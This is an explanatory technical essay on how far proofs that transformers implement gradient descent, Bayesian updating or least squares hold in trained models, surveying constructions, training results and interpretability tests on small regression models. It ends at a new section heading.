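# How far theoretical equivalences about transformers hold in real language models

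## What an equivalence claim says and how it can be tested

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. People design the training process, but nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, so researchers have tried to describe that procedure in more familiar terms.

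A popular way to study transformers is to prove that a transformer, or a simplified version of one, does the same thing as an older and better understood method. This method is usually gradient descent (improving a model by small corrections that reduce its error), Bayesian inference (updating probabilities on evidence) or kernel regression (averaging known answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new input). Some arguments about AI safety use these equivalences as premises. Their strength depends on what "the same thing" means in each proof and on whether the proof also applies to the language models people actually use.

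### Inside a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the other part, a small network called an MLP, processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector, so at any depth the vector at a position is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In the usual design, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions,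 which matters for the order of examples in a prompt.

The numbers inside the layers' matrices are the model's weights, and the numbers that flow through the layers on a particular input are its activations. Pretraining sets the weights by adjusting them over a huge body of text until the model predicts the next token well. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In-context learning does not change the weights, and the model instead adapts to a task from examples or instructions in its prompt. For example, a prompt might contain three film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a fourth for the model to label. Each labelled review is called a demonstration. Most of the equivalence proofs started as attempts to explain how a network with fixed weights can pick up a new task this way.

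### The formulas

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For every position a head computes three vectors, each by multiplying the position's residual-stream vector by a weight matrix: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In softmax attention, the standard version, the output at position $i$ is an average of the values, with weights that depend on how well the query matches each key:

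$$o_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}\, v_j$$

(Working implementations also divide the dot products by a constant.) Linear attention drops the exponential and the division:

$$o_i = \sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

Without the softmax, attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) describes removing it as the "first (and only) departure from the standard model". Most of the exact proofs depend on this seemingly small change.

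Gradient descent needs a model to correct and a measure of its error. Take a linear model that predicts $Wx$ for an input $x$, and $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. With half the mean squared error as the measure, one step replaces $W$ with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \eta \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{i} \big[ (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^{\top} \big]$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each example pushes $W$ in proportion to the error that $W$ makes on it. Fine-tuning a language model follows the same recipe with millions or billions of weights in place of $W$ and a different error measure. The phrase "in-context learning is gradient descent" is therefore ambiguous, as Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out. On one reading the prompt has the effect of fine-tuning the language model itself. On the other, the activations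 encode some much smaller model, and the layers improve that one. Evidence for the second reading is no evidence for the first.

Bayes' rule is simplest on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of a hypothesis's probability divided by the probability of its negation. For a hypothesis $c$, its negation $c'$ and evidence $x$, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write it as

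$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, and the second measures how much more probable the evidence is under $c$ than under $c'$. If the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, their contributions add up. Suppose $c$ starts at 1% and every demonstration is three times as probable under $c$ as under $c'$. Each demonstration then adds $\log 3$ to the log-odds. The probability itself follows an S-shaped curve, reaching about 8% after two demonstrations, 45% after four, 88% after six and 99% after eight. The rise in the middle looks sudden even though the evidence accumulates steadily.

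Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. A common recipe, contrastive activation addition, comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The experimenter collects prompts that show some property and prompts that show its opposite (harmful and harmless requests, say), records the activations $a_\ell(x)$ at one layer $\ell$ for each prompt, and subtracts one mean from the other:

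$$d = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in D_c} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{x \in D_{c'}} a_\ell(x)$$

Adding $m \cdot d$ to the activations at that layer pushes the model towards the property, or away from it if $m$ is negative. The recipe averages over hundreds of pairs because the two prompts in any single pair also differ in many irrelevant ways.

### Four kinds of claim

Some equivalences are pure algebra. In the original description, an attention layer stacks its heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplies that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, and observe that multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding the results gives exactly the same answer. This rewriting identity holds for any weights, so nobody needs to test it on a trained model. Because it also holds for a network with random weights, it cannot by itself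 explain what a model gained from training.

An existence result is a proof that some choice of weights makes a transformer carry out a given algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues construct weights with which one linear attention layer performs one step of gradient descent. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) give their own constructions and claim only that these show how large a network suffices "to implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

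The remaining two kinds are empirical. For a trained match, researchers train a transformer directly on a family of tasks, such as many small regression problems, and find that it learns to behave like the algorithm on those tasks. For a pretrained match, they find a similar resemblance in an ordinary language model trained on text.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) makes the most important distinction here, between two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, there exist transformer weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the equivalence holds for any weights that result from pretraining and for any well-defined task. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi complain that the literature supports the first hypothesis but is written as if it supported the second.

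A small example shows why the step fails. Suppose the prompt contains two demonstrations, input 1 with answer 2 and input 2 with answer 4, and then the new input 3. One step of gradient descent from $W = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$ gives $W = 0.5$, which predicts 1.5. Ridge regression, which fits a line while penalizing large weights, gives $W = 5/3$ with a penalty of 1, which predicts 5. Akyürek and colleagues prove that suitable transformer weights exist for each method, but a model with one fixed set of weights cannot answer both 1.5 and 5. The two existence results are compatible only because they concern different weights, and neither shows which weights training would reach. A third set of weights, with every value matrix equal to zero, would ignore the demonstrations.

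A trained match closes part of this gap by showing that training can find the right weights. But the network is trained only on sequences of alternating inputs and answers, all from the family of tasks on which the researchers later test it. Ordinary text lacks this structure, and Shen and colleagues object to using the same name for the abilities that the two kinds of training produce.

Their universal hypothesis covers every pretrained model and every task, so one counterexample would refute it. They concede that a restricted version might be more reasonable. Even if the universal claim is false, a match could still hold for some pretrained models on some tasks.

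### Same score, different algorithm

Comparing accuracy, the share of test questions answered correctly, is a very coarse way to look for a match, because two procedures can both score 80% while getting different questions wrong. Even if they agree on every answer, that shows only that they compute the same function. As Shen and colleagues point out, two sorting algorithms can produce the same list through quite different steps. Those steps matter for predicting anything beyond the final list, such as what comes out if the program stops halfway.

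Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that there is no precise general definition of when two algorithms are the same, even for simple step-by-step programs. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers takes remainders, while another computes each remainder in several steps by repeated subtraction. Whether these are one algorithm or two is debatable, and the answer seems to depend on why one is asking. An equivalence claim about transformers therefore has to specify the level of detail at which the match is supposed to hold. The claim that each layer performs one gradient step has consequences for the activations between layers, while the claim that the model predicts what gradient descent would predict concerns only the model's outputs.

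Sometimes input-output observations can't determine which mechanism a network uses, however many are collected. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that every recurrent network, meaning one with feedback loops, has a loop-free counterpart with the same input-output behaviour at any chosen time horizon. They also give a lower bound on the number of trials needed to establish a claim about mechanism. Let $D^*$ be the information per trial, under the best allocation of trials, that distinguishes the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If $D^*$ is zero, more trials of that kind don't help. If it is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim eventually, with error probability at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, this minimum is about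 300 trials.

### Six tests

Equivalence claims can still be tested despite these difficulties. An algorithm has many consequences besides its accuracy, and a model that lacks even one of them is not running that algorithm.

The most direct test compares outputs case by case. Akyürek and colleagues draw many sets of demonstrations, give each set to the transformer and to a textbook method, and average the squared difference between the two predictions. This can rule out any method whose predictions differ from the model's. The test can distinguish between methods only where their predictions differ, so Akyürek and colleagues include problems with fewer demonstrations than unknowns, where many lines fit the data perfectly and each method has its own way of choosing one. In the example above, least squares (the best-fitting line with no penalty) would answer 6, ridge regression 5 and copying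 the nearest neighbour's answer 4. For language models, Shen and colleagues compare the ten most probable next tokens and their probabilities, which reveals more than comparing the top answer alone.

A second test compares sensitivity, which is how much the prediction changes when the new input changes slightly. For a linear predictor, the sensitivity is the fitted $W$, which in the example is 2 for least squares and 0.5 for the single gradient step. This test rules out procedures that happen to agree at the tested inputs but have learned different rules. Von Oswald and colleagues use it, but warn that even after a good match "the underlying algorithms could still be different".

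One way to test an equivalence claim is to reorder the demonstrations. Shen and colleagues call an algorithm equivalent to in-context learning if a model with the demonstrations in its prompt always gives the same output as the model that the algorithm would produce from those demonstrations, run without them in the prompt. Reordering the demonstrations must therefore affect both outputs equally. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference to it, and any effect of order in the prompt rules out exact equivalence with it. A small effect is still compatible with an approximate match. An order effect also doesn't rule out equivalence with stochastic gradient descent, which takes examples one or a few at a time and so depends on their order.

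Testing on unfamiliar inputs can show whether a likeness holds only on the kind of data used in training. Von Oswald and colleagues train on inputs between −1 and 1 and then test on a wider range. If the transformer really performs a gradient step, it should fail in the same way when that step fails. In the example, multiplying both the inputs and the answers by ten while keeping $\eta = 0.1$ makes the single step overshoot to $W = 50$, although the correct value is still 2. A shared failure of this kind is better evidence than a shared success, because any competent method would produce the success.

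Another test compares the trained model with an untrained one. In-context learning comes from pretraining, so Deutch and colleagues reason that if a network with random weights scores as high as the trained one on some measure of similarity to gradient descent, the score cannot be a sign of anything learned. It may reflect the architecture, or just the measure. They show by calculation how the measure alone can produce a positive score. Two unrelated random vectors, each $\sqrt{3}$ times the length of an activation vector, are added to it separately, and all the vectors are then rescaled to length one. The cosine similarity between the two resulting changes is 1/4, rather than the zero one would expect, because the rescaling leaves a trace of the original vector in both changes.

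All five of these can reject an algorithm without looking for its intermediate steps inside the network, whereas causal intervention looks for those steps. It is the main experimental tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The basic technique is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the second prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one recorded from the first. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two cases.

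To test for an algorithm, the experimenter swaps a quantity that the algorithm is supposed to compute along the way. In the running example, some part of the network appears to hold the fitted $W$, which is 2 for least squares. The experimenter records the activations there on a second prompt, whose demonstrations imply $W = 3$, and transplants them into the first. If the network computes $W$ there and then multiplies it by the new input, its answer must change from 6 to 9. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A low score counts against the claim that the network stores this quantity in this place. It doesn't rule out the algorithm elsewhere in the network, which may have redundant circuits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists these among the risks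 of the method, along with transplants that create internal states the network would never reach by itself.

A high score means little if the map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such maps allow any network to be matched perfectly to any algorithm. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. The test can then reject algorithms again, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, which may be false for some of the quantities of interest.

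## Gradient descent inside small transformers trained on regression

The best evidence that a transformer can learn from its prompt by gradient descent comes from models trained on regression problems rather than text. Each prompt contains demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, whose answers follow a hidden linear rule $y_i = w x_i$, and then a new input. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations. These models are small, some with only one attention layer, so researchers can compare them with gradient descent in far more detail than a large language model allows. Models pretrained on ordinary text need to be tested separately.

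### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a linear model starts with weights $W_0$ and takes one gradient step on the squared error. The step changes its prediction for a new input $x$ by

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Each demonstration contributes the model's error on it, multiplied by the dot product of its input and the new input. Linear attention computes a sum of the same form, $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q)$. The two sums are equal if the keys are the demonstrations' inputs, the query is the new input, and the values are the errors scaled by $\eta/N$.

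Von Oswald and colleagues give matrices that have this effect. They put the input and answer of each demonstration into a single token $(x_i, y_i)$ and set

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

where $P$ multiplies the head's output before it joins the residual stream. The key and query matrices keep the input and discard the answer. The value matrix computes $W_0 x_i - y_i$, which is the error with its sign reversed, and puts it in the answer slot. The new input arrives as the token $(x, -W_0 x)$. The layer changes its answer slot to $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$, and flipping the sign gives the prediction after the step.

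With demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.2$, gradient descent averages $y_i x_i$ over the demonstrations to get $(2 + 8)/2 = 5$, then moves $W$ to $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. Its prediction is therefore 3. In the attention layer, the query 3 has dot products 3 and 6 with the keys 1 and 2. The values are −2 and −4, so the sum is $3 \times (-2) + 6 \times (-4) = -30$. Multiplying by $\eta/N = 0.1$ leaves −3 in the answer slot, and the sign flip gives 3 again. Raising $\eta$ to 0.4 moves $W$ to 2 and doubles both predictions to 6, the correct answer.

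A step size of 0.4 is exactly right for this prompt but not for others. With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which follow the same rule, one step of size 0.4 gives $W = 0.8$ and a prediction of 2.4. Someone running gradient descent by hand could choose a new step size for each problem, but the layer's step size $\eta$ is fixed in its weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

The layer also subtracts the improved model's prediction from each demonstration's answer, so with $\eta = 0.2$ the demonstrations become (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second copy of the layer takes a gradient step on these new demonstrations and adds 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. A second step of ordinary gradient descent gives $W = 1.5$ and therefore the same prediction. $K$ layers can thus carry out $K$ steps of gradient descent exactly without any activation containing $W$, so searching the network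 for a stored copy of $W$ would not reveal the computation.

### Why training would find this step

So far this shows only that such weights exist. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error (the loss) over many prompts, so it need not settle on these particular weights if others give a lower loss.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove that no others do, under specific assumptions. The model is one linear attention layer with a single head and no MLP. The inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. The hidden weights $w$ also come from a standard Gaussian, freshly for each prompt, and the answers contain independent Gaussian noise. Any setting of the layer's weights that minimizes the expected loss then produces the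 prediction

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

for some positive $\eta$. This is one gradient step from $W = 0$ (with the total squared error in place of the mean, so that $\eta$ absorbs the factor $1/N$).

On these problems the best possible predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance. Mahankali and colleagues prove that the layer's expected loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's linear rule and the ridge regression rule, so training moves the layer towards ridge regression. But ridge regression requires inverting a matrix computed from the inputs, and one layer of linear attention can only multiply and add, so the closest it can get is a gradient step.

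The gradient step thus results largely from the architecture. Mahankali and colleagues also consider answers generated by a nonlinear rule, such as a neural network with random weights. If the distribution of rules is unchanged by any rotation of the inputs, the optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem and cannot use the nonlinear structure.

The distribution of the inputs has more influence. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allow Gaussian inputs whose variance differs between directions, keep $w$ standard Gaussian and leave out the noise. The optimal layer then takes a preconditioned gradient step, meaning that it uses a different step size in each direction. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, its step size there is

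$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

For two directions with variances 1 and 1/16, and 20 demonstrations, the formula gives step sizes of about 0.91 and 8.4. With unlimited demonstrations, they would approach 1 and 16, the inverses of the variances. The second term in the denominator makes the steps smaller when there are few demonstrations. If all variances equal 1 and the inputs have $d$ dimensions, the formula reduces to the single step size $N/(N+d+1)$. For ten dimensions, this is 0.48 with ten demonstrations and 0.90 with a hundred.

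These step sizes reflect the training distribution. The layer doesn't compute them from the prompt, so it can't adapt if the variances change.

An optimum matters little if training never reaches it. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that idealized training with infinitely small steps converges to the optimum for one linear layer. Much less is known about deeper models. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues find the optimum only after forcing most of the weights to be zero. For any number of layers, they prove that the loss has critical points that correspond to preconditioned gradient descent. The loss is locally flat at a critical point but not necessarily at its minimum, and it can have several such points. They also trained a three-layer linear model on five-dimensional problems with unequal variances. The loss fell almost to zero and the weights approached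 the predicted preconditioner, while their distance from plain gradient descent stayed constant.

### How closely trained models match

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression problems, each with ten input dimensions and ten demonstrations. They compared it with one step of gradient descent starting from zero weights, with the step size tuned on 10,000 problems. On another 10,000 problems, the two methods had identical average loss, and their predictions and the sensitivity of those predictions to the new input agreed almost perfectly.

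Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the weights themselves, which are much less likely to match by chance. Doubling one matrix and halving another can leave a layer's output unchanged, so they first corrected for such rescaling. The trained matrices then looked like the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as both. The trained layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Applied repeatedly, both quickly diverged, but when the researchers multiplied the updates by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 repetitions. Based on these results, they call the trained models mesa-optimizers, meaning inner optimizers.

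The one-layer result seems solid. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to a regression model of systems that look up documents before answering. The trained linear layer and the constructed gradient step are nearly indistinguishable on new tasks here too. The paper treats the extension to many steps only as a guide to the linear case, not as a literal description of what a language model computes.

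The match with gradient descent gets looser as the model becomes more like a standard transformer. With softmax attention and one head, the layer couldn't reach the loss of a gradient step, and the agreement in predictions and sensitivities dropped considerably. Von Oswald and colleagues explain this with the approximation $\exp(z) \approx 1 + z$, which holds for small $z$. The $z$ term behaves like linear attention, but the 1 gives every demonstration the same extra weight, however dissimilar its input is to the query. A second head can subtract this unwanted part, and in a trained layer with two heads, the unwanted parts of the two weight matrices did nearly cancel. The agreement improved a lot, although matching the loss remained difficult.

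One softmax head can do better in the limit of very long prompts. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, with suitable weights, the head's output converges to a gradient step multiplied by a factor that can depend on the new input. The output therefore has the same direction as the gradient step but may differ in length. When the answer is a single number, this means only that the sign matches.

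Layer normalization, which standard transformers use to keep activations at a similar scale, also made the match with gradient descent worse. A linear layer with normalization had a higher loss than gradient descent on ordinary problems, but a lower loss on inputs much larger than those in training. Gradient descent fails on these larger inputs, and with normalization the model no longer fails in the same way.

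MLPs seem to disrupt the equivalence with gradient descent less. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a transformer, made of an MLP followed by one linear attention layer, to fit sine waves from ten points each. Its curves closely resembled those from an MLP whose output layer takes one gradient step. On this interpretation, the attention layer still learns a linear model, but from features the MLP has computed.

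Packing each input and its answer into one token is another simplification, since they would be separate in ordinary text. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer model matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because the first layer was used to copy each answer next to its input. They could train this model only with softmax in the first layer, so softmax was useful for the copying even though it disrupts the gradient step itself.

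### GD++ and its free parameter

Even purely linear models outperform plain gradient descent when they have more than one layer, so the two no longer match. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that applies the same layer twice and found that it beat two gradient steps. They introduced a modified algorithm, GD++, to describe what the model does.

Plain gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, and then there is hardly any progress along the flattest. GD++ reduces this imbalance by also transforming all the inputs in each layer:

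$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^{\top})\, x_j$$

Here $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the demonstrations' inputs, and $\gamma$ is a number to be chosen. A direction with curvature $\lambda$ ends up with curvature $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, curvatures of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5. Later gradient steps can make good progress in both directions.

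GD++ with a tuned $\gamma$ and step size matched the two-layer model almost perfectly, including on inputs outside the training range. For a five-layer model with separate weights in each layer, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a step size and a $\gamma$ per layer, ten parameters in all. They again report almost perfect agreement on ordinary problems, but the match deteriorated far from the training range, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the loss. A twelve-layer model with MLPs and four linear heads per layer also stayed close to twelve steps of GD++.

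A fair objection is that adding free parameters makes any algorithm easier to fit. Plain gradient descent made a definite but incorrect prediction about deeper models. GD++ came afterwards and was tuned to match them. If it had also failed, researchers could have tried other modifications, and after enough of them the claim that "transformers do gradient descent" would have ruled out very little.

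A defender might argue that this objection isn't fatal, because ten numbers are few compared with the five-layer model's two thousand or more weights, and the same ten have to fit thousands of problems at once.

Two further findings support it. Von Oswald and colleagues could read $\gamma$ directly from the weights of the looped two-layer models. With 25 demonstrations it was 0.099, close to the value they recommend based on their analysis of the curvatures. Ahn and colleagues derived GD++ without fitting anything, as a critical point of the training loss for inputs with equal variances. The objection still narrows the claim, because the deeper models follow some member of a broad family of gradient methods and the theory doesn't predict which one.

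### Convergence faster than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper models do something else altogether. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature and need far fewer steps. Fu and colleagues' main example is iterative Newton, which repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$:

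$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

Multiplying $M$ by $\sum_i y_i x_i$ gives the current estimate of the weights. For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5 and $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is 10, so the exact inverse 0.2 gives the correct weight 2. Starting from $M = 0.1$, Newton's method compares with gradient descent at $\eta = 0.2$ as follows:

| Newton updates | Gradient steps for the same result | Weight | Prediction for input 3 |
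|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.875 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.992 | 5.977 |

Each Newton update doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to reach the same accuracy. Measuring how fast a trained model's predictions improve from layer to layer can therefore distinguish the two methods.

Fu and colleagues trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on regression problems with 20 dimensions and up to 40 demonstrations. It had 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and ordinary softmax attention. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the model and trained a separate output map for each one. They then found how many Newton updates, or how many gradient steps, gave errors most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton updates. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and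 some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues used inputs with variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. They drew new directions for each prompt, so no fixed preconditioner stored in the weights could have corrected the imbalance. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these problems, but the transformer still did as well as 21 Newton updates, the same number as on problems with equal variances. This result is difficult to reconcile with the transformer taking one gradient step per layer, with or without the preconditioning in Ahn and colleagues' one-layer theorem.

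Fu and colleagues found that BFGS, which builds up curvature information as it goes, also fits this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the model runs Newton's method. They claim only that the model approximates *some* second-order method. They prove that $k + 8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton updates exactly, but the proof replaces softmax and lets every position attend to later ones, which the trained model cannot do. Their comparison is also flexible, since they choose the best-matching number of steps for each layer.

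The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. After $k$ steps of plain gradient descent, the weights depend on powers of $S$ up to roughly $k$, while $k$ Newton updates involve powers of order $2^k$. In GD++, the powers also grow exponentially, because each layer transforms inputs that earlier layers have already transformed. A curvature $\lambda$ becomes a polynomial in $\lambda$ of degree 3 after one layer and degree 9 after two. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that reaches second-order speed by implicitly approximating the inverse. Whether to call this gradient descent is partly a matter of taste, but plain gradient descent is too slow to explain the deeper models.

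### Least squares without iteration

A transformer might also skip the iterations and compute the answer from a formula. For a line with a slope and an intercept, the least-squares prediction at a new input $u$ is

$$\hat{y}(u) = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means of the demonstrations' inputs and answers, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, and $C$ is their covariance with the answers. In the running example, $\bar{x} = 1.5$, $\bar{y} = 3$, $V = 0.25$ and $C = 0.5$, so the prediction at 3 is $3 + 2 \times 1.5 = 6$.

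The obstacle is the division by $V$, because linear attention can only multiply and add. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, uses layer normalization for this step, since it divides a vector by its own standard deviation. If the weights make the vector's largest entries $V$ and $-V$, its standard deviation is proportional to $V$, so normalization divides the remaining entries by $V$. Akyürek and colleagues had already used this method. Hagiwara's network is very small, with two layers, two heads and vectors of length four. The first layer computes the means and the second does the remaining computation. This version needs many demonstrations, because the averages include the new input, which skews them. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), removes this requirement by masking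 the new input out of the averages.

Hagiwara then trained networks of this size to see whether they would learn the formula. If a network divides by $V$ through normalization, $1/V$ should correlate strongly with the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of ten training runs and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the other eight, although most of those eight predicted about equally well. One run with a correlation of 0.46 had a smaller error than one with 0.99. Networks with the same architecture and kind of training data apparently reached similar accuracy in different ways.

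The run that Hagiwara examined most closely had an average squared error of 0.000058. Four gradient steps with a well-chosen step size reach 0.000061, so accuracy alone couldn't distinguish the formula from gradient descent. Training also favoured the formula, because the target was the least-squares prediction instead of the true answer and a penalty on the output weights encouraged compact solutions. Hagiwara suggests that the network uses a formula because two layers are too few for enough gradient steps, and that larger networks might iterate instead.

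### Ten times larger answers

If every answer in the prompt becomes ten times larger while the inputs stay the same, the prediction from each of these methods also becomes ten times larger. This property is easy to test, and it holds for any number of gradient steps from zero, GD++, Newton's method and the least-squares formula. For example, with the demonstrations (1, 20) and (2, 40), one gradient step of size 0.2 predicts 30 instead of 3. The error also grows tenfold, and the squared error grows a hundredfold.

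Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested a 12-layer softmax transformer by making the hidden regression weights, and therefore the answers, ten times larger while keeping the input distribution fixed. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$, while gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept the same order of precision.

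This counts equally against the second-order account and gradient descent, at least as general descriptions of what such models do, because a model that had learned any of these procedures exactly would have passed the test. The models may still approximate one of them on prompts like those in their training data, which is the kind Fu and colleagues used in their comparisons.

Von Oswald and colleagues' good results outside the training range don't contradict this. With the constructed weights, a linear attention layer produces outputs proportional to the answers, so a layer that learns those weights automatically does well outside that range too. For models with more than two layers, they also clipped all values to between −10 and 10 in both the transformer and gradient descent, which limits how large the errors of either can get.

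Liu and colleagues found a related problem within the training range. The squared error of their transformers levelled off at around $10^{-8}$, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, although more layers should act as more iterations and so give greater precision. Gradient descent reached an error about a million times smaller. They trace part of the problem to multiplication. They prove that a single head of softmax attention can't square a number exactly for all inputs, and the squared error of an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply never fell below $10^{-6}$. Linear attention doesn't have this limitation. With a special training procedure, they taught a three-layer model with linear attention to perform a single gradient step almost to the limits of computer arithmetic, but they had to give it the result of the step as its training target.

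### Tasks that do not average to zero

The optimality theorems for one layer assume that the hidden weights $w$ average to zero across tasks, which makes zero the natural starting point for gradient descent. If the weights averaged 1 instead, starting from 1 would make more sense.

Von Oswald and colleagues' construction allows this, but only if the new input's token already contains the starting prediction. Suppose $W_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, with the usual demonstrations. The errors are now 1 and 2, the gradient step moves $W$ to 1.5, and the correct output is 4.5. The layer computes only the change in the prediction, 1.5, so the answer slot must already contain the initial prediction, 3. In the standard training set-up that slot contains zero, so the layer would output 1.5 instead of 4.5.

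*The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equivalence breaks when the average task weight isn't zero. A trained linear attention layer is then persistently worse than one gradient step from the right starting point. Adding heads helps only until there is one more head than input dimensions, and it never closes the gap. Adding a trainable vector that supplies an initial guess for each new input does close it. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that multi-layer transformers can carry out several gradient steps from any starting weights, though this is again an existence result.

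Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on two pretrained language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having them rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. Including an explicit initial guess in the prompt consistently lowered the squared error, which they take as a sign that the models use the guess as a starting point for their in-context updates. The result fits that interpretation but is weak evidence for gradient descent, because a sensible first guess would also help a model that averaged it with its own estimate, or one that copied it whenever the demonstrations were unclear.

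## Gradient descent as an account of in-context learning in language models

The regression models were trained only to learn from their prompts, whereas an ordinary language model is trained on text and learns in context as a by-product. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that gradient descent explains this case too, claiming that demonstrations in a prompt have the effect of fine-tuning the language model itself. The regression experiments support only the much weaker claim that the activations encode some small linear model.

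### From a weight update to attention

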